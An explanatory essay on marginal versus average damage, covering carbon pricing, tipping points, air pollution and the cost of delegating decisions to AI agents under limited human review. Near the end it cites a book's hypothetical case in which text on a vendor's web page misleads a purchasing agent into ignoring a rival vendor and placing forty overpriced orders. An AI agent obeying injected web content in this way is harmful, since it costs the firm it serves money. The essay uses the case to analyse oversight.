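The US government no longer uses these figures. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the group of agencies that had kept a common estimate. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), issued that May by the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. It added that even agencies that must count the tonnes emitted should not price them, on the grounds that the uncertainties are too great and that such figures would mislead the public when set beside more certain costs.

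EPA has followed this approach. In 2024 it used the social cost of greenhouse gases to assess new limits on vehicle emissions. When it repealed all such limits in February 2026, it estimated that the repeal would add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions through 2055 but gave no value for the climate damage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). EPA estimated that the repeal's net effect ranged from a loss of $180 billion to a gain of $920 billion, depending on the scenario. At the 2023 report's price for a 2030 tonne, the extra emissions would cost about $1.9 trillion before discounting to the present, more than the largest gain in that range.

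The agency also left out climate damage when it proposed to repeal carbon limits for power plants, as E&E News reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. It completed that repeal in September 2026. In *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) criticise the decision on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group that is suing to overturn it.

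Uncertainty is a serious objection to any single figure for carbon, and it would be a stronger objection to a shadow price for delegation, which has no comparable research behind it. But leaving a harm out of a sum has the same effect as pricing it at zero. A federal appeals court made this point in 2008 when it sent back a fuel economy rule that had ignored carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

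### Fewer emissions, higher price

According to National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?*, EPA's 2023 values assume about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions from 2000 to 2300, whereas earlier government estimates assumed an average of 17,195 billion. Yet the cost of a tonne emitted in 2050 rose from $85 to $310. If damage is convex, a lower baseline should lower the cost of each additional tonne. The article calls the result a paradox because, it argues, the harm from the next tonne depends entirely on the total quantity in the baseline.

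The word "entirely" is wrong because the harm from the next tonne depends on the damage curve and the discount rate as well as on where the baseline lies on the curve, and EPA changed all three. On the curve D = q², the slope at 30 units is 60, while on the steeper curve D = 5q², the slope at only 10 units is 100. The National Review article itself mentions several of the other changes, including a cut in the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent and new estimates of harm to health and crops.

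Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, show how much such changes can matter. They built one of the models that EPA used, with a median projection in which annual emissions fall to about 40 percent of today's level by 2100. Starting from a 2016 version of DICE, they replaced its parts in stages and recalculated the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020:

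- The original model gave $44.
- New projections of emissions, population and income, a new climate model and a new discounting method that starts at 3 percent raised it to $59.
- New damage functions raised it to $80.
- A starting discount rate of 2 percent raised it to $185.

The last step multiplies the cost by 2.3, more than either of the others. But these figures explain the gap between two models, not the gap between EPA's values and the government's earlier ones, which came from several models. Rennert and colleagues also changed the emissions projection together with other inputs, so their comparison doesn't show how much the lower emissions alone reduced the cost. The critics' arithmetic about the baseline is correct, but measuring that effect would require a run with the old emissions projection and everything else updated.

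### Why no unit is the last

Removing any one of a hundred identical units would reduce the harm by the same amount, as in the earlier example with pairs. A molecule of carbon dioxide from 1950 that is still in the air traps as much heat this year as one from last year. So even if the hundredth unit adds more harm than the first, there is no physical basis for setting a higher marginal price for latecomers than for the people who added the first few.

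The order does affect how much harm each unit has done over its life. An early unit did less harm per year at first, when there were few others, but it has been doing harm for longer. That history is irrelevant to anyone deciding what to do now. A firm that handed its hiring to an AI system when few others did, and could take it back today, would cause the same marginal damage by continuing as an otherwise identical firm would by starting.

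A firm that delegates a kind of decision to AI early therefore can't use the low marginal harm at that point to estimate the harm from a lasting change. If nearly everyone will later delegate the same kind of decision, and the harm curve is convex, the firm's continued delegation will add harm at the later, higher marginal rate. If the firm can easily reverse the change, the later harm depends on a later decision, and the early marginal harm is a fair guide to the harm from a trial.

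### Acts that lead to further acts

Some acts cause others. A firm that lets software negotiate its purchases may push its suppliers to let software handle their sales, because human staff can't keep up with the pace of the offers. Suppose each act leads on average to r further acts, and each of those to r more. One act then produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r),

as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.2, the full cost is 1.25 times the cost of the first act alone. At 0.5 it is twice as much, and at 0.9 ten times as much. Errors in r matter most when it is high, since moving from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the answer, while moving from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only an eighth. At r = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and acts keep multiplying until something outside the formula stops them.

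The feedback can also be negative. An extra car slows traffic, so some other drivers stay off the road. If each act prevents half of another, r is −0.5 and the full effect is two-thirds of the direct one.

The formula assumes that every act in the chain does equal harm and that the acts follow without delay. On a convex damage curve, the induced acts do more harm because they add to a higher total, so the multiplier understates the harm. Delay makes the multiplier overstate it, because analysts discount later harm. If each period's harm is given 0.9 times the weight of the previous period's and r = 0.5, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. Acts that would have happened anyway belong in the baseline, not in r.

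Whether the first actor should pay for the whole chain depends on what the others pay. If the supplier already pays a charge equal to the harm from its own delegation, charging the purchaser for that harm too would count it twice. If the supplier pays nothing, the purchaser's decision leads to harm that no one has taken into account, so the purchaser's charge should include the multiplier.

Even EPA's 2023 carbon estimates leave out most interactions between different kinds of damage, and feedbacks within and between natural and human systems. One of the agency's peer reviewers, Fisher-Vanden, warned that these omissions were significant, would bias the results, and could move the estimates in either direction. EPA replied that it had expanded its discussion of the problem, that its values were probably too low, and that better treatment of feedbacks was a longer-term goal. No one appears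 to have measured r for delegated decisions, so the examples above only illustrate the arithmetic.

### Blocks too large for the slope

Marginal damage describes the effect of a small addition, because the slope of the damage curve changes over a large one. Let q now be a share between 0 and 1, with damage D = q², and suppose one decision raises q from 0.3 to 0.5.

| Method | Estimated extra harm |
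|---|---|
| Average damage at 0.3, times 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Slope at 0.3, times 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Incremental damage, 0.5² − 0.3² | 0.16 |
| Slope at 0.5, times 0.2 | 0.20 |

The exact answer is 0.16. Using the slope at the starting point omits a quarter of the harm, and using the average omits more than half. For this curve, adding a block of size m to an existing quantity q adds 2qm + m² of harm, and the slope includes only the first term. It omits m/(2q + m) of the total, so the error depends on the size of the block relative to the existing quantity. A block equal to 2 percent of the existing quantity produces an error of about 1 percent. The same block produces a larger error on a steeper curve.

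By this standard, even a national policy can count as small. The 8.3 billion tonnes from the repeal of the US vehicle limits are less than 0.2% of the emissions that EPA projected through 2300. If damage grows with the square of total emissions, the error from multiplying those tonnes by a marginal price is well under 1%, far smaller than the uncertainty in the price itself.

For reductions, the error is reversed, and multiplying the saving from the first act by the number of acts overstates the total. In Boyles and colleagues' two-road example, moving one driver from the crowded short road to the long one saves the other drivers about 40 minutes in total. A navigation company that moved 754 drivers, enough to reach the best traffic pattern, might expect to save 754 × 40, or about 30,200 minutes. The actual saving is about 13,900 minutes, because each driver who moves makes the short road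 less crowded and the long road more crowded.

Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental harm from raw material to disposal, involves a similar choice. Practitioners multiply each emission, or each litre of water used, by a factor for the harm per unit. A marginal factor suits a small change against a fixed background, such as one factory's extra water use. An average factor suits a total that makes up most of the background, such as all the water a region uses. Boulay, Benini and Sala (2020) argue that the choice should depend on context and scale, using a measure of water scarcity as their example. Mark Huijbregts and colleagues have proposed average factors that measure the distance between the present state of the environment and a preferred one. These avoid a problem with marginal factors on concave curves, where extra pollution appears to do almost no further harm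 to a river that has already lost most of its life.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that a project is too small to change how rich people will be. That assumption can fail for very large projects, such as a global emissions target or a hydropower dam in a small economy. If a project makes people much richer or poorer, it also changes how much a further dollar is worth to them. *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* (Dietz and Hepburn, 2013) finds that marginal methods can then get the size of the net benefit badly wrong, and sometimes its sign.

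Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each extra dollar matters less to people who have more. Losing 20 of 100 units of consumption then reduces wellbeing by 0.223. A marginal calculation, which values every lost unit as if consumption were still 100, gives 0.200. It understates the loss even if the physical harm is exactly proportional to the size of the project.

### One disposition, millions of requests

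A developer of AI models makes decisions of this larger kind, because training gives a model dispositions, or lasting tendencies in how it responds. When a user asks for help choosing a school or a supplier, for example, the model might tend to pick one, or it might set out the options and leave the choice to the user. If millions of people use the model, that one tendency shapes its responses to millions of requests.

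Suppose, for illustration, that a society makes a billion decisions a year and delegates 300 million of them to AI, a share of 0.3, and that harm equals the square of the share. One more delegated decision then adds 0.6 billionths of a unit of harm. A person deciding whether to let the model pick a supplier can use that figure, because nothing they do will noticeably change the share. But if a new disposition in the model leads people to delegate another 200 million decisions, the share rises to 0.5 and harm rises by 0.16, or 0.8 billionths per decision. A developer who multiplied the single-decision figure by 200 million would estimate the added harm at only 0.12.

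This difference can be unimportant even when the number of requests is large. If the disposition shifted only two million decisions, the share would rise by 0.002, and the single-decision figure would be too low by about a third of one percent. The developer should still count the harm from all two million decisions, but could do so by multiplying the single-decision figure by two million. That estimate becomes inaccurate only when the model's decisions make up a substantial part of the total, or when the harm curve bends sharply near the starting point.

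A model's disposition might seem to be many acts rather than one, because the model receives each request separately and every user is free to ignore the answer. On this view, each delegation does only a little harm, and nobody makes a single large decision.

That argument doesn't reduce the total. If the share rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in 200 steps, and an analyst estimates the harm of each step from the slope at that point, the estimates add up to 0.16, apart from a tiny rounding error. They add up to only 0.12 if the analyst treats every step as though it were the first. A user can reasonably treat the other requests as fixed, since they will go ahead whatever that user does. The developer can't, because the same training choice affects all of them. The model's responses also aren't independent in the way that different people's decisions are. If a model reliably hands a certain kind of choice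 back to one user, it will usually do the same for others who ask in a similar way.

The objection is stronger as a warning about the size of the block. Many users would follow the model's advice under either disposition, and some would overrule it under both. Others will switch to a competitor's model if this one keeps handing choices back to them. The incremental damage should cover only the decisions that people delegate because of the disposition. If the new tendency applied to 200 million requests but changed who decided in only 50 million of them, the share would rise to 0.35 and the harm by 0.0325, about a fifth of the earlier figure. A developer can count the requests from its own records, but finding out how often the disposition changed who decided would require comparing users of models with different dispositions.

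## What happens to the cost of one more act near and past a tipping point?

A damage curve bends most sharply at a tipping point, the quantity beyond which a system shifts to a worse state that is hard to reverse. A lake may stay clear for years while fertiliser washes in from nearby farms, then turn green with algae and stay green even after the farms cut back. The damage from one more tonne of fertiliser depends on where the tipping point lies and on whether anyone can tell the lake has passed it.

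### A tipping point in a known place

Suppose that the lake turns at the 60th tonne of fertiliser, that this causes harm L, and that fertiliser does no other harm. The marginal damage is then L for the 60th tonne and zero for every other tonne. Average damage is zero up to the 59th tonne, jumps to L/60 at the 60th, and falls to L/100 by the 100th. Past the tipping point, average damage therefore exceeds marginal damage.

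If sixty farmers each plan to spread one tonne this spring, any one of them can save the lake by holding back, so each farmer's marginal damage is L. If sixty-one plan to, no single farmer can save it, and each one's marginal damage is zero. Any two could still save it by both holding back, so the incremental damage of a pair of tonnes is L, even though neither tonne adds any damage when the other sixty are spread.

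### A tipping point in an unknown place

Usually nobody knows where the tipping point is. Let the quantity q run from 0 to 1, let F(q) be the probability that the tipping point lies at or below q, and let f(q), the probability density, be the slope of F. Then

expected total damage = F(q) × L

expected marginal damage = f(q) × L.

If the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, F(q) = q and f(q) = 1. Expected total damage is then qL, a straight line, and expected marginal and average damage both equal L at every q. So a harm that comes all at once need not make the expected damage curve convex. The curve is convex if people think a high tipping point is more likely than a low one. With F(q) = q², for example, expected marginal damage is twice the average.

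Those figures apply to someone choosing a quantity in advance. If someone has already reached q and can see that the system has not tipped, the tipping point must lie in the remaining 1 − q. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit added, of crossing the tipping point given that it has not yet been crossed. Here it is 1/(1 − q), so a small addition causes expected damage of L/(1 − q) per unit. That is 1.25L at q = 0.2, 2L at q = 0.5 and 5L at q = 0.8.

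The two answers are consistent. From the start, there is a 0.2 chance that the system will still be intact at 0.8, where the expected damage from further acts is 5L per unit, and a 0.8 chance that it will have tipped, after which further acts do no more damage. The weighted average is L. An intact system shows no damage until it tips, so a long record of harmless acts is a poor guide to the expected damage from the next one.

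The steep rise to 5L comes from the belief that the tipping point can't lie beyond 1. Other beliefs give other results.

| Belief about the tipping point | F(q) | Cost at 0.2 if intact | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1 | q | 1.25L | 2L | 5L |
| Same hazard rate at every quantity | 1 − e^(−q) | L | L | L |
| Possibly very far away | q/(1 + q) | 0.83L | 0.67L | 0.56L |

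In the last row, each harmless step is evidence that the system is robust, so the next step looks safer, whereas in the first row each one uses up some of the safe range. People who argue about whether years of trouble-free delegation to AI are reassuring may disagree about which row applies, and those years alone can't show which one does.

Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014) adds this kind of learning to a climate-economy model based on DICE. The policymaker doesn't know which temperature would tip the climate. In the model, temperatures already reached without tipping count as safe, and the policymaker updates the odds of tipping at higher ones. In the simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5 °C.

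In a model of this kind, tipping can happen only when the level reaches a new high, so a society that stops at 0.5 runs no further risk. In other models, each year has its own chance of tipping, which depends on the level that year, so holding the level steady is risky too. At 1 percent a year, the chance of tipping within fifty years is 39 percent. An act that permanently raises the annual chance to 1.1 percent raises the fifty-year chance to 42 percent. Lowering the level is worth more in these models because it reduces the risk in every remaining year.

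### When a crossing takes time to show

The figure of 5L assumes that people can see whether the system has tipped. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, reaching an untried level of the stock may start a catastrophe that appears only after a random delay, so past actions may already have started one. The paper calls this the "legacy of the past" and shows how to measure it from prior beliefs and the history of the stock.

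As a simple model of delay, suppose again that the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and let v be the probability that a crossing would have shown by now. The probability of seeing no sign of trouble at q is then 1 − vq, so one more unit adds expected damage of L/(1 − vq), before any discounting for the delay.

| Chance that a crossing would have shown | Cost of one more unit at 0.8 | Chance that the system has already tipped |
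|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5L | 0% |
| 90% | 3.6L | 29% |
| 50% | 1.7L | 67% |
| 0% | L | 80% |

A delay between crossing a tipping point and seeing the effects makes the situation worse, but it lowers the expected damage from one more unit. If there is only an even chance that a crossing would be visible by now, the system has probably tipped already, in which case another unit adds no further damage.

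The lower figure leaves out the value of waiting, so it doesn't justify going on. If people pause at 0.8 and no trouble appears, v rises towards 100 percent and they learn that 0.8 is safe. Liski and Salanié find that the best policy can be to stop and resume later. An earlier version, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019), finds that a rapid past rise in the stock calls for more caution and less experimentation in total, because most of the consequences are still to come.

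Delegating decisions to AI could involve similar delays. A bank that lets an AI system make its loan decisions may not find out that its staff can no longer do the job until it tries to take the work back.

### Tipping points in climate models

Climate scientists have identified several possible tipping points, including the disintegration of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, made the broadest attempt to estimate their economic cost. They found 52 papers that modelled the economics of at least one tipping point, kept the 21 with a basis in geophysics, and rebuilt those papers' components for eight tipping points in a single model. Some of the eight are gradual processes, such as thawing permafrost, while others are events whose chance in each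 period rises with temperature. Dietz and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times with and without an extra pulse of carbon dioxide in 2020.

Together, the eight tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon by 24.5 percent, from about $52 to $65 per tonne. Methane from the ocean floor contributed 13.1 percent and thawing permafrost 8.4 percent. Two of the eight lowered the cost. One was a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation, which reduces warming in some countries. The Amazon added just 0.1 percent, because the model included only the carbon released by its dieback, which equals about five years of emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

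These tipping points add less damage per degree at higher temperatures. Dietz and colleagues estimate that they reduce consumption per person by about 1 percent at 3 °C of warming and 1.4 percent at 6 °C, an average of about 0.33 percentage points per degree for the first three degrees and 0.13 for the next three. Part of the reason is that melting ice and snow expose darker ground and water, which absorb more heat, and this feedback weakens as less ice is left to melt.

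To account for tipping points, Barrage and Nordhaus added a loss of 1 percent of output at 3 °C to the DICE-2023 damage function, based on the estimate by Dietz and colleagues. Their function rises with the square of temperature, so this loss grows to 4 percent at 6 °C, almost three times the 1.4 percent that Dietz and colleagues found. Using 1.4 percent would reduce the total loss at 6 °C from 12.5 percent of output to about 9.9 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus also caution that their function leaves out any threshold at 1.5 or 2 °C that the tipping-point study did not cover.

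The figures at high temperatures may be low because of what the studies omit. Dietz and colleagues left out several known tipping points and 12 of the 56 possible interactions between the eight they did model, and they think their estimate is probably too low. In 2022 they answered critics in a letter and, according to Gernot Wagner's page on the study, called the estimates "a probable lower bound" in its title.

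A few very bad outcomes account for much of the expected increase in the social cost of carbon. When Dietz and colleagues varied all their uncertain assumptions together, the expected increase was 43 percent, with a 95 percent range from about zero to 186 percent, and the cost at least doubled in roughly a tenth of the runs. Assuming that people strongly dislike risk raised the expected increase to 58 percent, although the median increase was only 22 percent.

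Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, found a larger effect using a model in which the timing, speed and harm of tipping are uncertain, and later cooling doesn't reverse it. When only economic growth is uncertain, a tonne of carbon emitted in 2005 costs $61, or about $17 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Adding tipping risk raises the cost per tonne of carbon to $125 in their main case, and to $354 under other assumptions that they consider plausible. The higher costs come from tipping events that are bad but not catastrophic, and they find that the cost rises in proportion to the variance of the uncertain damage.

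Tipping risk affects both when to cut emissions and how much to tax them. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Climate Change 2007*, cost-benefit studies with smooth damage curves tend to support postponing emission cuts, because marginal damage rises slowly for several decades. Adding even a small probability of a catastrophic surprise can substantially change the best near-term carbon tax.

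### Harm that follows an S-shape

Many systems change over a range instead of at a single point. Harm then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as little remains to lose. A common formula is the logistic curve. With a steepness of 10, a centre at 0.5 and a maximum harm of 1, it is

D(q) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(q − 0.5))).

Its slope is 10 × D × (1 − D).

| Quantity | Total damage | Average damage | Marginal damage | Marginal ÷ average |
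|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 1.49 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.26 | 1.49 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Marginal damage peaks at 0.5. Average damage keeps rising until about 0.68, where the two are equal, and then declines slowly. At 0.8, marginal damage is 0.45, the same as at 0.2, though total damage is twenty times higher. Measuring marginal damage alone therefore doesn't show whether most of the damage has already happened or is still to come.

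An analyst with data only from the lower half of the curve would also go wrong. Marginal damage rises more than fivefold from 0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with a power curve that keeps getting steeper. Such a curve would greatly overstate the marginal damage at 0.8.

The same S-shape can describe beliefs about a sudden tipping point that people think is probably near 0.5. D(q) is then the probability of having crossed it, and the hazard rate is 10 × D. If people can see that the system is still intact, the expected damage from one more unit is 0.47L at 0.2, 5L at 0.5 and 9.5L at 0.8. A graph of expected harm looks the same whether harm builds up gradually along the curve or the curve gives the probability of a collapse. But at 0.8 the next unit adds little harm in the first case and about twenty times as much in the second, if the collapse has not happened.

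### Dirty air and clean air

Fine-particle air pollution may be the best-studied harm for which the next unit might do less damage than the average one. Fine particles (PM2.5) are less than 2.5 micrometres across and get deep into the lungs. Economic and regulatory models commonly assume that their harm is convex, with little danger below a safe limit. If the harm curve instead flattens as pollution rises, an extra microgram does more harm to someone breathing clean air than to someone breathing dirty air.

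Miller, Molitor and Zou tested this in *The Nonlinear Effects of Air Pollution on Health* (2024) using wildfire smoke, which drifts hundreds of miles and varies in concentration with the wind. They used daily records of deaths and emergency visits among Americans aged 65 and over from 2007 to 2019, comparing each county with itself on the same calendar day in other years. Smoke caused about 10,000 early deaths a year at the 2019 population. They found no drop in deaths in the following weeks, so the smoke was not just killing people who would have died within days anyway. Health damage rose steeply from small to medium smoke exposures, then levelled off at about 6 micrograms per cubic metre of added PM2.5.

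This is strong evidence on the shape of the curve, because the wind determined who breathed the smoke, rather than people's choice of where to live. But it covers exposures of a few days. Miller and colleagues also note that people may protect themselves more when the air is visibly bad. If so, the curve flattens partly because people stay indoors, and a count of deaths leaves out that burden.

Evidence on long-term exposure is mixed. *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality* (2024), a review for the World Health Organization's guidelines, lists six studies that found no departure from a straight-line relationship between exposure and deaths from all causes. Large European and Canadian studies and one from China found curves that flattened as exposure rose. A study of US Medicare patients found a curve that was steepest in its middle range, with lower risk below about 10 micrograms.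 But according to *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort* (2025), another analysis of Medicare patients found that each additional 10 micrograms raised the risk of death by 7 percent overall and by 14 percent in years when exposure was below 12 micrograms.

Errors in measuring exposure and the choice of statistical model could also explain some of the apparent flattening, a possibility that *Model misspecification, measurement error, and apparent supralinearity in the concentration-response relationship* (2024) examines. In *Expert perspectives on exposure-response functions for urban health policy*, Williams, Andersen and colleagues (2025) conclude that the evidence is not yet strong enough to abandon the straight line for long-term exposure, but that researchers should test other shapes.

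One reason to use a risk curve that flattens at very high concentrations is to keep the predicted risks biologically plausible, and *Meteorologically Driven Changes in Future Global Air Quality* (2026) uses such a curve for this reason. *Applying Integrated Exposure-Response Functions to PM2.5 Pollution in India* (2018) gives an estimate for chronic lung disease: going from 100 to 110 micrograms raises the logarithm of relative risk by 7 percent. Exposure rises by 10 percent, so on that scale the next microgram does about 0.7 times the average harm per microgram.

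Cutting pollution in a dirty city can prevent more harm than cutting it in a clean one, even if the damage curve is flatter there. If a microgram does half as much harm per person in the dirty city but ten times as many people breathe the air, removing it prevents five times as much harm.

### When the marginal price leads to the worse outcome

When the damage curve is convex and benefits don't accelerate, a society can find the best quantity of an activity by small steps. It expands the activity while the next unit's benefit exceeds its marginal damage, and cuts back when the benefit is less. If the damage curve flattens, this method can fail to find the best quantity.

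Suppose each unit of an activity brings a benefit of 1, so that q units bring q, and damage follows the logistic curve above. A society starting from zero gains by expanding the activity until marginal damage reaches 1, at q = 0.29, where the net benefit is 0.18. But marginal damage falls below 1 again at q = 0.71. If a society has already reached 0.8, expanding further brings a benefit of 1 per unit and damage of 0.45, so it expands, and the net gain from each step is larger than the last. It ends at q = 1, with a total net benefit of less than 0.01. A tax equal to marginal damage wouldn't stop it, because people would pay 0.45 per unit for a benefit of 1.

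Both 0.29 and 1 are local optima, so any small move away from either makes things worse. A society can also err by stopping too early. If each unit brought a benefit of 1.3, the best level would be 1, but a society starting from zero would stop at 0.33.

William Baumol and David Bradford showed in 1972 that harmful side effects can create this problem. For example, a smoky factory may share a valley with an open-air laundry. The smoke can't cost the laundry more than its whole business, so the total damage must eventually level off, and more smoke does the laundry no further harm once it has closed. The valley may do best with only one of the two businesses, but small changes while both operate won't reveal which. Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, conclude that sufficiently strong side effects leave society with several local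 optima, sometimes many. Prices and taxes can't change which outcomes are possible, and they may direct the economy away from the best one.

Someone therefore has to compare totals at distant points rather than slopes at the present one. This requires an estimate of the whole curve, which is harder to get than an estimate of the local slope. Once a society has chosen a target, it can limit the quantity directly. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, had already proposed starting from somewhat arbitrary standards of environmental quality, arguing that marginal damage had rarely proved measurable.

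The best target can depend on where a society starts. In the example with a benefit of 1, suppose that cutting back costs 0.5 per unit removed. A society that starts below about 0.67 should cut back to 0.35, while one that starts above 0.67 should go on to 1, because cutting back would cost more than it gains. Economists call such a dividing line a Skiba point. Lemoine and Traeger explain in *Tipping points and ambiguity* (2012) that, in models where everyone knows the thresholds, these points separate the starting conditions from which tipping is the best policy from those in which it isn't.

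### If most is lost, does one more matter?

Where the damage curve flattens, one more act makes little difference, as people sometimes argue when much damage has already happened. This doesn't mean that the present level of damage is acceptable or that reversing course would achieve little.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems make 80 percent of a society's decisions, that harm follows the logistic curve above, and that each tenth of the decisions delegated brings a benefit of 0.1. Taking back one tenth would reduce harm by only 0.07, less than the benefit lost. But taking back the third tenth, from 60 to 50 percent, would reduce it by 0.23. Cutting the share from 80 to 20 percent would give up 0.6 of benefit and remove 0.91 of harm. An analyst who multiplied the marginal damage at 80 percent by the size of the cut would expect it to remove only 0.27 of harm, and would advise against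 it.

That calculation assumes that harm falls along the same curve it rose. If the loss is permanent, undoing the acts that caused it recovers nothing, and the argument that one more act doesn't matter is much stronger. The argument can even apply shortly before a loss. The Intergovernmental Panel's 2007 report describes a study by Klaus Keller and colleagues, who found that if a collapse of the Atlantic circulation seemed very likely soon, accepting it might make more economic sense than paying for expensive emission cuts. This justifies doing nothing only if the loss is close to certain and there is no further tipping point ahead.

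Hysteresis is the case between full recovery and permanent loss, in which a system can recover, but only at a level well below the one at which it tipped. Suppose it tips when q rises to 0.6 and recovers when q falls to 0.3. At 0.8, adding or removing a small unit changes nothing today. But if people intend to return to 0.3, they must later remove every unit they add now, so the cost of one more act is the discounted cost of undoing it. If there is only an even chance that they will ever attempt the return, the cost is half that, and it is zero only if they will never attempt it.

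Further damage can also prevent recovery. *Renewable Natural Resources with Tipping Points* (2025) models a resource such as a fish stock, which reproduces quickly when plentiful and slowly once it falls below a threshold. The best harvesting plan lets a stock below the threshold recover if it is still large enough. If overfishing has left it too small, the best plan no longer restores it unless someone adds fish from outside. A boat that keeps fishing after the stock has fallen below the threshold may therefore barely reduce this year's catch but take the stock below the level from which recovery is worthwhile.

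## Do unchecked errors and shared models make later delegations costlier?

The delegation examples so far all used assumed harm curves. Whether the real curve is convex depends partly on how one delegated decision adds to the harm from others. An unchecked error might carry over from one decision to the next, or a single model might make the same error in thousands of places at once. Short formulas describe both effects, but researchers have only partly measured these effects.

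### Errors that spread through unchecked work

An AI agent is a system that takes actions itself, such as placing orders or changing code. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model a firm that must choose what share of its agent's actions to leave unreviewed. Let a be that share, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action when people review nearly all the others. Errors can pass into other actions that nobody reviews, so the harm per unreviewed action rises to h(1 + βa), where β measures how readily errors spread. The expected cost per action is then

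T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The harm part is ha + hβa². The average harm per unreviewed action is therefore h(1 + βa), and the marginal harm, its slope, is h(1 + 2βa). The marginal harm is higher by hβa because each additional unreviewed action also makes errors in the others more harmful.

The firm saves money by leaving another action unreviewed as long as the marginal harm is below c. Setting h(1 + 2βa) equal to c gives the best share,

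a* = (c − h)/(2βh).

If h is at least c, the firm should review everything. If the formula gives more than 1, it should review nothing.

In the book's main example, β is 1.5, h is "a third of review cost", and the best share is 0.78. A share of 0.78 matches an h of 0.3c. If h is exactly a third of c, the best share is 0.67, as in the table below, where h is 1 and c is 3.

| Share unreviewed | Average harm | Marginal harm | Total cost per action |
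|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.50 |
| 0.67 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.50 |

A firm that compared the review cost of 3 with the average harm would stop reviewing altogether, because the average never rises above 2.5. In this example, that mistake would make the firm's costs only 7 percent higher than they would be at the best share.

The answer depends heavily on β. The firm in the table should review none of its agent's actions if β is 0.5 and two-thirds of them if β is 3. Darapaneni and colleagues assumed the value of β. They call the model conceptual and say its parameters "are not estimated anywhere".

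β can be interpreted as the number of later actions that each unreviewed error reaches, with the error doing further harm only in those that nobody reviews. On that reading, the formula counts only one step of spread. If errors kept spreading in the same way, the harm per unreviewed action would be h/(1 − βa), which has the same multiplier as for acts that lead to further acts. With β at 1.5, this harm would have no limit once the unreviewed share reached 0.67.

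Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate spread with an imagined purchasing agent. Text on a vendor's web page misleads the agent into ignoring a rival vendor, and it places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. But if the orders are similar in size, each wastes about the same amount, so the harm is linear. It would be convex if the orders also damaged other work, for example by putting false prices into a budget that another agent used without review.

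A formula in the same book gives a concave curve. If each handover in a chain of agents loses 3 percent of what remains of the user's intention, five handovers lose 14.1 percent of the original and ten lose 26.3 percent. Each handover therefore loses slightly less than the one before.

### When output grows and reviewers do not

A firm may not be able to choose its unreviewed share, because it has a limited number of reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, uses the standard condition from queueing theory that work must arrive more slowly than reviewers can handle it, or the queue keeps growing. Delays become serious well before work arrives that fast. In the simplest queueing model, waiting and review together take, on average, twice as long as review alone when reviewers are busy half the time, and ten times as long when they are busy 90 percent of the time.

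Reviewers may check each AI output less carefully as their queue grows. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, each minute spent on one output delays everything behind it, so reviewers put less effort into an output when the queue is longer, even if it looks just as risky. Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge the work, which would separately make later delegations more harmful.

Suppose reviewers can check 100 actions a week, each unreviewed action does 1 unit of harm, and reviewed actions do none. The next table shows the harm as agents produce more actions, first with no spread of errors and then with β = 1.5.

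| Actions a week | Unreviewed | Average harm, no spread | One more action, no spread | Average harm, β = 1.5 | One more action, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 2.49 |

Limited review capacity makes the next action more harmful than the average one even if errors never spread, because the average includes the 100 actions that people check. At 200 actions, the next one does twice the average harm, but at 1,000 it does only 1.1 times as much. When errors spread, the harm from one more action rises toward a limit of 2.5, because the unreviewed share can't exceed 1. Once people review only a tiny share of actions, harm in this model grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions.

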